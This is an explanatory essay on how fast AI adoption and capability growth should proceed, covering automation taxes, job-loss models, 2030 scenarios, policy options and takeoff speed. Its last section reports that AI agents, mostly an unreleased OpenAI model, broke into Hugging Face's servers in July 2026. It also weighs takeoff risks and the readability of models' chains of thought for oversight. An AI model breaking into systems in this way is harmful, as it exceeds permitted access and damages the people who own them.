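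Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that only 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs, the kind that machines can most easily take over, left them each year. At that rate, half would still be there after about 26 years, competing with machines that keep getting cheaper. If the machines are taxed slightly, firms forgo only those that barely pay for themselves, so output hardly falls, but wages rise for everyone still doing the work. Lehr and Restrepo recommend a tax of 7.5 to 10 per cent for 1985 to 1995, then a gradual reduction to 1 per cent no earlier than 2020. Automation of routine jobs reduced the affected workers' welfare by 1 to 3 per cent, and the tax would have turned that loss into a gain of up to 1 per cent.

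They apply the same method to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years from 1990. That speed would have been right if workers had moved out of the exposed industries at 20 per cent a year, but they moved at about 3 per cent. Under the best policy, tariffs would still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began.

Lehr and Restrepo do not recommend slower technical progress. A tax discourages only the least useful machines and raises money that the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes even the most useful machines more expensive and raises no money. They estimate that slower progress would have brought no gain in the cases of routine jobs and Chinese imports, even without a tax. If they are right, concern for displaced workers is a reason to slow the adoption of AI but not the growth of its capabilities, at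 least while governments can tax its use. They add that a government able to pay displaced workers directly wouldn't need the tax, but that those workers are hard to identify. They cite an estimate that American aid for workers displaced by trade rose by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings lost to trade.

The argument for taxing robots in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) depends on workers' age. In its model, people choose between routine and non-routine occupations when they start work and can never switch. Robots lower the pay of older routine workers, who chose their occupation before they could know this would happen. The government would like to help them but can observe only people's incomes, so if it is too generous to low-paid people, some highly paid people will cut their hours to get the same support. Taxing robots narrows the pay gap, which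 makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government give more support.

The best tax in the 2020 revision of their paper is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then falls to zero, because the older workers have retired and the government wants young people to choose non-routine work. Under the full plan, which also redesigns the income tax, 88 per cent of new workers choose non-routine work in the first decade, compared with 71 per cent under existing taxes. In a summary on the policy site VoxEU, the three economists say most earlier upheavals were slow enough for older people to keep their jobs while their children adapted. They think automation now moves too quickly for that.

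These recommendations are similar but rest on different reasons, which is some evidence that the case for slower adoption doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption. But all three studies are about machines replacing routine labour over decades, and in all three, displaced workers, or at least their children, still have a wide range of work that the machines cannot do.

### Why steady progress can still bring sudden losses

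Levy Yeyati assumes a smooth adoption curve. In two other models from late 2026, employment could collapse abruptly even if AI improves in small steps.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an imaginary economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders and writers are each good at their own task and bad at the other's, so a coder working alone produces little. A team with both is nearly three times as competent as either kind of specialist alone, and it can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. People and AI systems also differ in how well they coordinate, which determines how well a group stays productive as it grows.

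In one scenario, AI works alongside people in the same firm, and its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4 on a scale where the best human scores 9. The firm reduces its specialist staff smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another, AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms can undercut all-human firms. All twelve then lose their jobs together, without having seen any colleagues laid off first.

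Imas and colleagues offer these as scenarios, not forecasts. Real firms have different costs and clients, so they wouldn't all become uncompetitive on the same day. The sudden loss of one industry is also easier to believe than the sudden loss of every job. AI agents still coordinate badly, and in tests the paper cites, groups of them failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. But this means the improvement that would trigger the second scenario may still lie ahead.

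In the other model, firms automate because their neighbours do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) consider law offices, design studios and similar businesses in one region, all of which already use AI. Each can keep a team of specialists, who produce better work but draw fixed salaries, or replace the team with AI that it pays for by the job. Specialists spend part of their salaries at other local businesses, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere.

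Suppose clients from outside the region spend $300,000 a year at each firm. A team costs $100,000, and its members spend half of that on local services. After AI fees, a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of every dollar of sales, and a firm without one keeps 50. If all firms keep their teams, each sells $350,000 and makes a profit of $180,000 after salaries. A single firm that automated would make only $175,000. If all firms automate, each firm's sales fall to $300,000 and its profit to $150,000, and a single firm that rebuilt its team would make $140,000. Both situations are stable because no firm gains by switching alone, although every firm earns more when all keep their teams.

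With these numbers, if firms look only at current profits, keeping a team is more profitable as long as at least two thirds of the region's firms keep theirs. If AI improves slightly, so that automated firms keep 51 cents of each dollar instead of 50, that threshold rises to about 90 per cent. In a region where 80 per cent of firms have teams, those firms then start to automate. Each one that does so shrinks the market for the rest, so the process continues even if AI never improves again. If firms look ahead, expectations alone can start the process, because a firm that expects its neighbours to automate also expects fewer customers.

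Banerjee and Wang propose a levy on automated firms, paid directly to firms with teams. It would need no public money and would end once the teams returned. A general slowdown might only postpone the collapse, because AI that improves slowly eventually crosses the same threshold.

The argument is strongest for a small region that buys its AI from elsewhere. Local ownership of the businesses doesn't remove the trap, because the AI fees leave the region no matter who owns the businesses. In a country with its own AI companies, some of the fees would come back as domestic spending. The argument also depends on teams of people and AI doing better work than AI alone, or equally good work with lower AI fees. Superhuman AI could remove both advantages, and every firm would then automate regardless of what its neighbours did.

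### How much depends on the assumptions

Levy Yeyati's welfare measure treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so a shareholder's gain can cancel out an equal loss to someone who can no longer pay her rent. Anyone who gives that loss more weight would require a gain above 7.2 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the value that workers' skills and seniority lose as soon as a job disappears, which accounts for much of the lasting damage that layoffs do to earnings. Those losses happen on both paths, but they come earlier on the fast one.

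Other choices exaggerate the harm from fast adoption. Levy Yeyati gives no value to free time in the queue, and he doesn't shorten a worker's remaining career as she waits. The required gain also depends on how we value time after leaving the labour force. If we value it at 30 per cent of lost earnings instead of 58, the required gain rises to 9.5 per cent, and at 72 per cent it falls to 6.1.

The weakest evidence is on capacity, which Levy Yeyati assumes because nobody has measured it. In the United States, 2.6 per cent of the workforce is more than four million people a year. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, although most people find new jobs without it. He also has to guess how crowded the system was when the people in his survey gave up work. With other reasonable guesses, the gain needed for output to break even ranges from 8.4 to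 12.1 per cent, but the welfare figure barely changes.

If retraining capacity grows by 5 per cent a year instead of staying fixed, the gain needed for welfare to break even falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 per cent. If capacity is twice as large from the start, the gain needed falls to 3.4 per cent. Expanding retraining before layoffs begin could therefore prevent much of the same harm as slower adoption, without delaying the benefits of AI.

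That assumes workers are held back mainly by a shortage of training places. Levy Yeyati's figure of nine and a half months describes people who enrolled in a programme, who are probably more willing and able to change jobs than most. Lehr and Restrepo's estimate covers everyone in routine jobs, including those who haven't been laid off. At their rate of 2.7 per cent a year, only about a third of workers would have moved by the end of a 14.6-year transition. If workers stay in routine jobs because of age, family or a lack of other work they could do, more training places won't help much, and even the slow path is too fast for most of them.

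The biggest assumption in Levy Yeyati's model is that AI never takes over the jobs that people retrain for, so nobody loses a second job. The required gain is 3.8 per cent if AI finally takes over 25 per cent of work, 7.2 per cent if it takes over 35 per cent, and 9.9 per cent if it takes over 45 per cent. The required gain grows faster than the amount of automation, but we can't infer from these results what would happen near 100 per cent, where there would be hardly any jobs left to retrain for.

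In *GATE* (2025), a model of economic growth under AI automation, workers crowd into a set of tasks that keeps shrinking as AI advances. If they move slowly, the tasks that still need people limit the growth of the whole economy. Slow retraining then delays the gains from AI as well as hurting workers, which strengthens the case for spending on retraining.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how competitive firms could instead automate too slowly. This happens if displaced workers earn more in new jobs, such as building data centres and power plants, than they did in their old ones, because each firm that automates then raises other firms' sales. In past episodes, displaced workers ended up with lower pay, and firms had a reason to automate too much. Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, would narrow the gap between workers' old and new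 pay.

Slower adoption also delays the benefits of automation. Levy Yeyati counts only the delayed productivity and leaves out other benefits, such as earlier medical treatments. Even so, his results don't support delaying indefinitely. By his formula for extremely slow adoption, some adoption is better than none if it raises productivity by at least about half a per cent. The best speed lies between extremely slow and instant adoption, and depends on how large the productivity gain is and how crowded retraining becomes.

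If AI raised productivity by half, the faster of his two paths would easily pass both tests at every level of capacity he considers. But an AI that powerful would probably also take over far more than 35 per cent of work. The tests also compare totals, so an economy can pass them while the 82 people in every 1,000 who never work again receive nothing. How those people fare would depend on who owns the AI and what governments do with the extra income.

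## How much could work be disrupted by 2030, and what could soften it?

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of work and asks what difference the speed makes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves the amount of automation open and calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for American jobs and pay by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, published it in September.

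The model has two groups of workers. Knowledge workers are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who hold about 62 per cent of American jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians, cooks and drivers, does work that AI doesn't directly affect.

The first two inputs are the share of all tasks that AI could affect and the share of that work people use it for. Korinek and colleagues put them at 14 and 10 per cent in mid-2026. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, about 1.4 per cent. This is a rough estimate, based partly on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. The other main inputs are how much more productive AI makes a task, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear for people to do.

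In the modest scenario, AI reaches 4 per cent of work by 2030, makes that work 35 per cent more productive, and replaces the worker half the time. In the substantial scenario, it reaches 12 per cent of work, raises its productivity by 57 per cent, and replaces the worker three times in four. In the extreme scenario, it reaches 30 per cent of work, or about half of all knowledge work. Productivity on those tasks more than doubles, AI replaces the worker nine times in ten, and no new tasks appear.

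### From the office to other work

When AI takes over part of an insurer's work, the insurer wants fewer claims clerks at their current wage. It could keep them all by cutting their pay, but pay adjusts slowly. In the model, half the gap between the actual wage and the one that would keep everyone employed closes each year. Meanwhile, the insurer doesn't replace clerks who quit, and if that isn't enough, it lays others off.

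Korinek and colleagues assume that a clerk who loses her job looks for work both inside and outside knowledge work. In normal times, her search for work outside it, for example as an electrician, is only 17 per cent as effective as her search for another office job. They derive this figure from government records for 2010 to 2019, in which 19 per cent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it outside knowledge work. They lower the 17 per cent to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one. Managers and professionals switch much less often than sales and office staff, and switching is presumably harder when many people try at once. Employers outside knowledge work also advertise only some of their extra jobs each month. Unemployment rises when knowledge work shrinks faster than other employers hire the people who lose their jobs.

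| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
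| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy, and as a group they earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Knowledge workers' total earnings fall by 31 per cent, and other workers' earnings rise by nearly the same amount of money. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent better off.

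Whether knowledge workers lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to adjust halfway, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of knowledge workers would be unemployed.

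Compensating workers for their losses can be harder when AI is less productive. Suppose AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and investors are slow to add new capital. Output is then 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, and restoring knowledge workers' income would take 84 per cent of the gain.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They leave out advances in robotics, so the 34 per cent pay rise for electricians and cooks depends on robots being unable to do those jobs by 2030. They also ignore the fall in demand when people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to further job losses. As Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes, they leave out politics too, including opposition to data centres and calls to pause AI. In their scenarios,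 a knowledge worker who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of her new group, whereas the long-serving workers in Jacobson and colleagues' study of layoffs lost a quarter of their earnings.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists other objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others felt that the modest one already understates what the data show.

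### What the public and the forecasters expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. The researchers did not ask respondents to predict unemployment, but used a model to simulate an economy from each person's answers.

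The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. The median estimate of how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation was about eight months, compared with the three months a job search normally takes. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was output 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely. About 30 per cent of respondents thought AI would save no time at all, even on a task that suited it, and 49 per cent thought it would at least halve the time.

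*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, March 2026) reports economic forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their forecasts don't reflect AI progress since then.

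The median economist expected unemployment of 5 per cent in 2030. Economists raised the forecast only to 6 per cent when asked to assume that AI would by then outperform people at most mental and physical tasks. Unemployment is twice that in Korinek's extreme scenario, even though AI there does only about half of knowledge work and no manual work. AI experts forecast 8 per cent unemployment in 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with the economists' 6 per cent.

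Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists' median forecast was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute part of that fall, roughly 10 million workers, to AI. The economists' combined forecasts give about a one in seven chance that the share falls below 45 per cent.

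Opinions differed more within each group than between groups. Economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy in the long run than about whether it would arrive soon, so news of more capable models may not settle the argument.

### What has happened so far

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks millions of American workers using records from the payroll company ADP. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people rather than firing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

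Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and the losses are mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace work, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their work. We would expect this pattern if AI were at least partly responsible.

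France looks similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Yet firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as would be expected from other firms' records. In Denmark, according to Karger and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is the cause.

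Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026. Nor did these graduates' unemployment rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change that result.

These findings can all be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager is missing from the payroll figures for programmers, but she isn't unemployed. Many young women likewise found other work when telephone companies stopped hiring operators. Surveys about lost jobs also miss the graduate, because she can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes one such survey, a YouGov poll of 1,250 American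 workers in which only about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023.

### A small effect or an early one?

The effects are small partly because most firms still use little AI. Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite put the share of American firms using it at 18 per cent in late 2025, and Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put it at about a quarter by December 2026. These figures overstate use, because a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI to only a handful of tasks. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that white-collar workers might yet experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

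A law firm can buy access to an AI model in an afternoon, but it then has to decide which documents to give the model, who checks its work, and who is liable for its mistakes. Until the firm reorganises around those decisions, a better model may change little. Economists in the Chicago study compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

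So today's figures are consistent with either a small effect that stays small or the start of a large one. Unemployment won't be enough to tell these apart soon, because even in the substantial scenario it is only 4.6 per cent in 2030, well within its usual range. The share of work done with AI would be more informative. The growth curves in Korinek's model imply that this share will rise from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to about 1.9 per cent in mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one. To detect the difference, statisticians would need to ask people how much of their work they do with AI, not only whether their employer uses it.

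Comparing firms would also help. If firms that used AI heavily began to shed experienced staff while similar firms that used it less kept theirs, that would be strong evidence that a large effect is coming. If hiring of young people kept falling just as fast at firms that barely used AI, something else would probably be responsible. The length of job searches also matters, because the same number of layoffs causes much more unemployment if former office workers can't get into other occupations.

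The labour share is a weaker test because it had been shrinking for years before it reached a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That figure, reported by Axios, uses a different measure from the one in Korinek's model. Korinek told Axios that the speed of progress and adoption should become clear in the next year or two, but the paper's scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, and an ordinary recession could hide the early signs.

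### Help that grows with unemployment

Many economists want to act before it's clear how much AI will disrupt work. "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab released in July 2026, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, but doesn't specify which institutions to build. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it came out, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

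Anthropic (2026) was more specific a month earlier, in its *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. At about 5 per cent unemployment, the company recommends wage insurance, training grants, investment accounts for all Americans, and tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and make monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job. It would also support rules on how fast firms displace workers, as long as they bind every firm, because a firm that slows down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, Anthropic expects permanent redistribution and new taxes to become necessary, but it isn't ready to recommend particular ones.

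Unemployment is a familiar trigger for policy measures, but it may respond late. Korinek's substantial scenario never gets beyond the first level, even though knowledge workers earn slightly less than they would have without AI and capital owners' share of national income rises by four percentage points. In the extreme scenario, unemployment triples in three and a half years, with most of the rise after 2027, so Congress would have little time to design the next set of measures. Anthropic suggests also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

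Anthropic sells the technology that would cause the displacement. Generous public support would make that technology more acceptable to voters, and other taxpayers could pay much of the cost. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share but doesn't say how much that is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $350 million for research on economic policy and a fellowship programme, a tiny sum compared with the transfers in the extreme scenario. Still, the framework cites evidence against some of its own proposals.

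### Insurance against losing a job

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time. Congress extended it during the recession that began in 2007 and during the Covid pandemic. In the studies that Anthropic cites, the extensions did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. When benefits ran out, families' spending dropped sharply, and other programmes filled only part of the gap. Economists in the Chicago study expected that a more generous version, paying 75 per cent of a displaced worker's previous salary for up to 18 months, would not change the size of the labour force.

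The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends relying on unemployment insurance because it already exists in all 50 states, whereas a basic income would need a new administrative system and an enormous budget. But many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that were overwhelmed by pandemic claims. And Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the program was never designed for large, prolonged disruptions. It also offers little to the young people who have suffered most so far, since someone who has never had a job generally can't claim it.

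If displacement were permanent, benefits would have to last for years. It would then be hard to justify tying them to old salaries, because a former lawyer would receive more than a former clerk indefinitely, although neither was working. Anthropic would therefore gradually move everyone towards the same payment, which would turn unemployment insurance into something close to a basic income for people without jobs.

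The United States has offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below that age. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the results, the scheme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. It also paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

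That is the most impressive result for any of these measures, because both income and work improved. But Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so the American success may not carry over to other programmes. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it can help an office worker who becomes a hospital porter but would be useless if machines did nearly all the work.

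### Retraining

In the Chicago study, 72 per cent of economists supported giving displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for training and related help, the most support for any policy on the list. They expected it to raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point in 2030, or about 1.3 million people. But Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, a review of American public retraining programmes since the 1930s, finds little evidence that they have worked.

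Some newer programmes, which train people for jobs that particular employers are trying to fill, have done better. Anthropic cites trials in which participants' incomes rose significantly. These programmes usually serve low-paid workers and screen applicants for basic skills and motivation. They may do less for a 55-year-old manager who has to start again at the bottom of another trade, and mass layoffs could leave her waiting for a place.

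AI may also take over the jobs that people retrain for, and several participants in the Chicago study feared that it could advance faster than people can retrain. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends supporting several kinds of training instead of relying on one, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. But no mix of training would be enough if AI and robots permanently took over most jobs.

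### Cash and capital

Unconditional cash goes to people whether or not they work. In one of the largest American trials, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year, much less than the extra cash they received, so their total income still rose.

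Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and let them keep it if they found a job. Over the main year of the evaluation, the recipients worked about six days more than other unemployed people, although a change in the benefit rules partway through makes the comparison less clear. Cash did not make most people give up work in either trial.

A basic income could continue if displacement were permanent, and a drop in working hours would matter less in an economy that needed less human labour. But paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, or about a tenth of current output. In the extreme scenario, a similar share of a much larger economy could replace all the income knowledge workers lost, but only if the government could direct the money to them. If the money were spread across everyone, it would replace a small part of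 a programmer's salary. We also can't learn from a trial with 1,000 people how wages and prices would respond if the whole country received the payments.

People can also live without wages if they own enough capital. Alaska comes closest to testing shared ownership. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a public investment fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend left total employment unchanged and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The payment is too small to show what people would do if they could live on it.

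Anthropic wants to extend the federal government's new investment accounts for children to all working-age adults, starting with young people and those in jobs exposed to AI. The company acknowledges that the accounts would do little for anyone who lost a job soon, because they take years to grow. Korinek and colleagues assume a 6.5 per cent return on capital without AI. At that rate, a person would need about $185,000 to draw $12,000 a year. The richest tenth of American households held 71 per cent of the country's wealth in 2023, and economists in the Chicago study expected that share to reach 80 per cent by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

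The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic would like them to hold stakes in AI companies too. Savers would then share more directly in the profits from AI, but would also lose more if those companies failed. The companies would gain a new source of investment and millions of voters with a reason to want AI companies' shares to rise.

If labour permanently lost most of its value, broad ownership of capital would help people more than any form of job insurance, because their income would rise with capital's share of the economy. But most people would need their stake before they lost their wages, since afterwards they would have little money to buy one. If a government waited until unemployment passed 10 per cent to distribute shares, their price would already have risen, and people might have less power to demand them.

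## Does a slower or smoother rise in capability make accidents and attacks less damaging?

Job losses depend on how quickly firms put AI to use, but an accident or attack can happen before any firm has used the system. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the attack. How quickly capabilities improve can therefore matter even while adoption is slow.

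A slower rise gives researchers more time to study how current systems fail, and software companies more time to repair weaknesses, before stronger systems arrive. A smoother rise makes small failures likely to come before large ones. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, one that can break into a test server will probably come before one that can shut down a power grid. On a fast but smooth path, people would see the small failure and have perhaps a few weeks to react, whereas on a slow path with jumps they might have ten quiet years and then face the large failure without warning.

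### The case for a slow takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. They noted that people had argued a lot about which was more likely but much less about which was better.

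Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff, mainly because it would allow more and better safety research. Nobody in 2014 knew what form advanced AI would take, so much of the early work might prove useless. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems close to advanced AI, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the danger coming, and might support safety research as widely as it supports work on climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could produce perhaps hundreds of times as much research as everyone had done before.

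The first prediction has held up well. Today's models reason in ordinary language, in a text called a chain of thought, which researchers can read for clues about why a model did something. Ord said in a July 2026 interview that earlier thinkers would have found this miraculous (80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He still thinks far too little effort goes into safety, given the risk.

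A slower route can also be more dangerous in other ways. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered AI that imitates the brain, which would be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear design. They suggested that it could still be preferable, because its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself. Ord now thinks that research which makes AI's reasoning unreadable in exchange for a large gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done. Such research would make the system harder to understand without slowing the rise in capability.

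### Starting early to go slowly later

OpenAI's leaders concluded that if a slow takeoff is preferable, it should begin soon, though this doesn't obviously follow. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) sets out the strongest case its two writers could make for this view, although neither fully accepted it.

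They concede that starting late and then going slowly would be better still. But they argue that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely, partly because unused computing power could build up in the meantime (a compute overhang).

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years while factories keep making chips. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, the computing power used in the biggest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If the supply of chips kept growing at that rate, the first developer to resume could use about 20 times as much computing power as before the ban. If researchers also kept making training three times as efficient each year, the jump would be equivalent to about a 180-fold increase in computing power. The public would never see the intermediate systems or their failures.

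The example assumes that companies keep buying chips they aren't allowed to use for training. They would need some chips to run existing models, but Ord points out that a long ban could discourage speculative investment and that governments could restrict the machines that make chips. No government has tried such a ban, so nobody knows how large the overhang would be.

Starting early has not produced a slow rise so far. Companies put new chips to use quickly, which kept the overhang small, but they also spent far more on chips and redirected existing factories towards AI. According to the Forethought paper, the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply. The same objection appears in the title of a February 2024 post, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*.

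The early start was also supposed to make cooperation easier. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all Western, and most took the dangers seriously. The 2023 essay was right that this might not last, since China now has capable developers of its own. But the companies didn't agree on limits while cooperation was easier. Altman and two colleagues suggested capping how much AI's abilities could grow each year, but more than three years later there is no cap.

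Another premise is that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments usually respond to problems they can see. One reader of the essay guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three later. If so, an early start is better only if the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought they were ten times as valuable for safety research. Neither reader had measured anything, but the argument depends on both how many months a pause gains and loses and how much those months are worth.

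The last premise is that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives this some support. The task was to improve how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

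The essay also suggests that releasing powerful models may be safer than holding them back, because people then encounter each level of capability in turn. Steady releases don't guarantee this. Anyone who knew only OpenAI's public products in July would not have known about the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Another reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more power to make AGI arrive sooner than to control what happens next, especially if AI starts doing the research.

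### A century of change in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what the last hundred years would have been like if they had taken ten. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

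If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would simply run faster. But if AI mainly sped up invention, people would still need a night's sleep and a few weeks to understand a new weapon, and elections would still come every few years. The paper compares this to living through the twentieth century's inventions at their usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

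The argument that this could happen starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the amount of research AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, the paper estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. It raises this to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows about 10-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

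The margin is wide enough that the conclusion can hold despite large errors in the growth rates. It is less secure if extra thinking can't replace physical experiments at all. A million AI biologists would still have to wait five years to find out whether a drug is safe after that long. The paper replies that mathematics and software could advance quickly even if medicine didn't, but that would fall short of a century's progress in every field.

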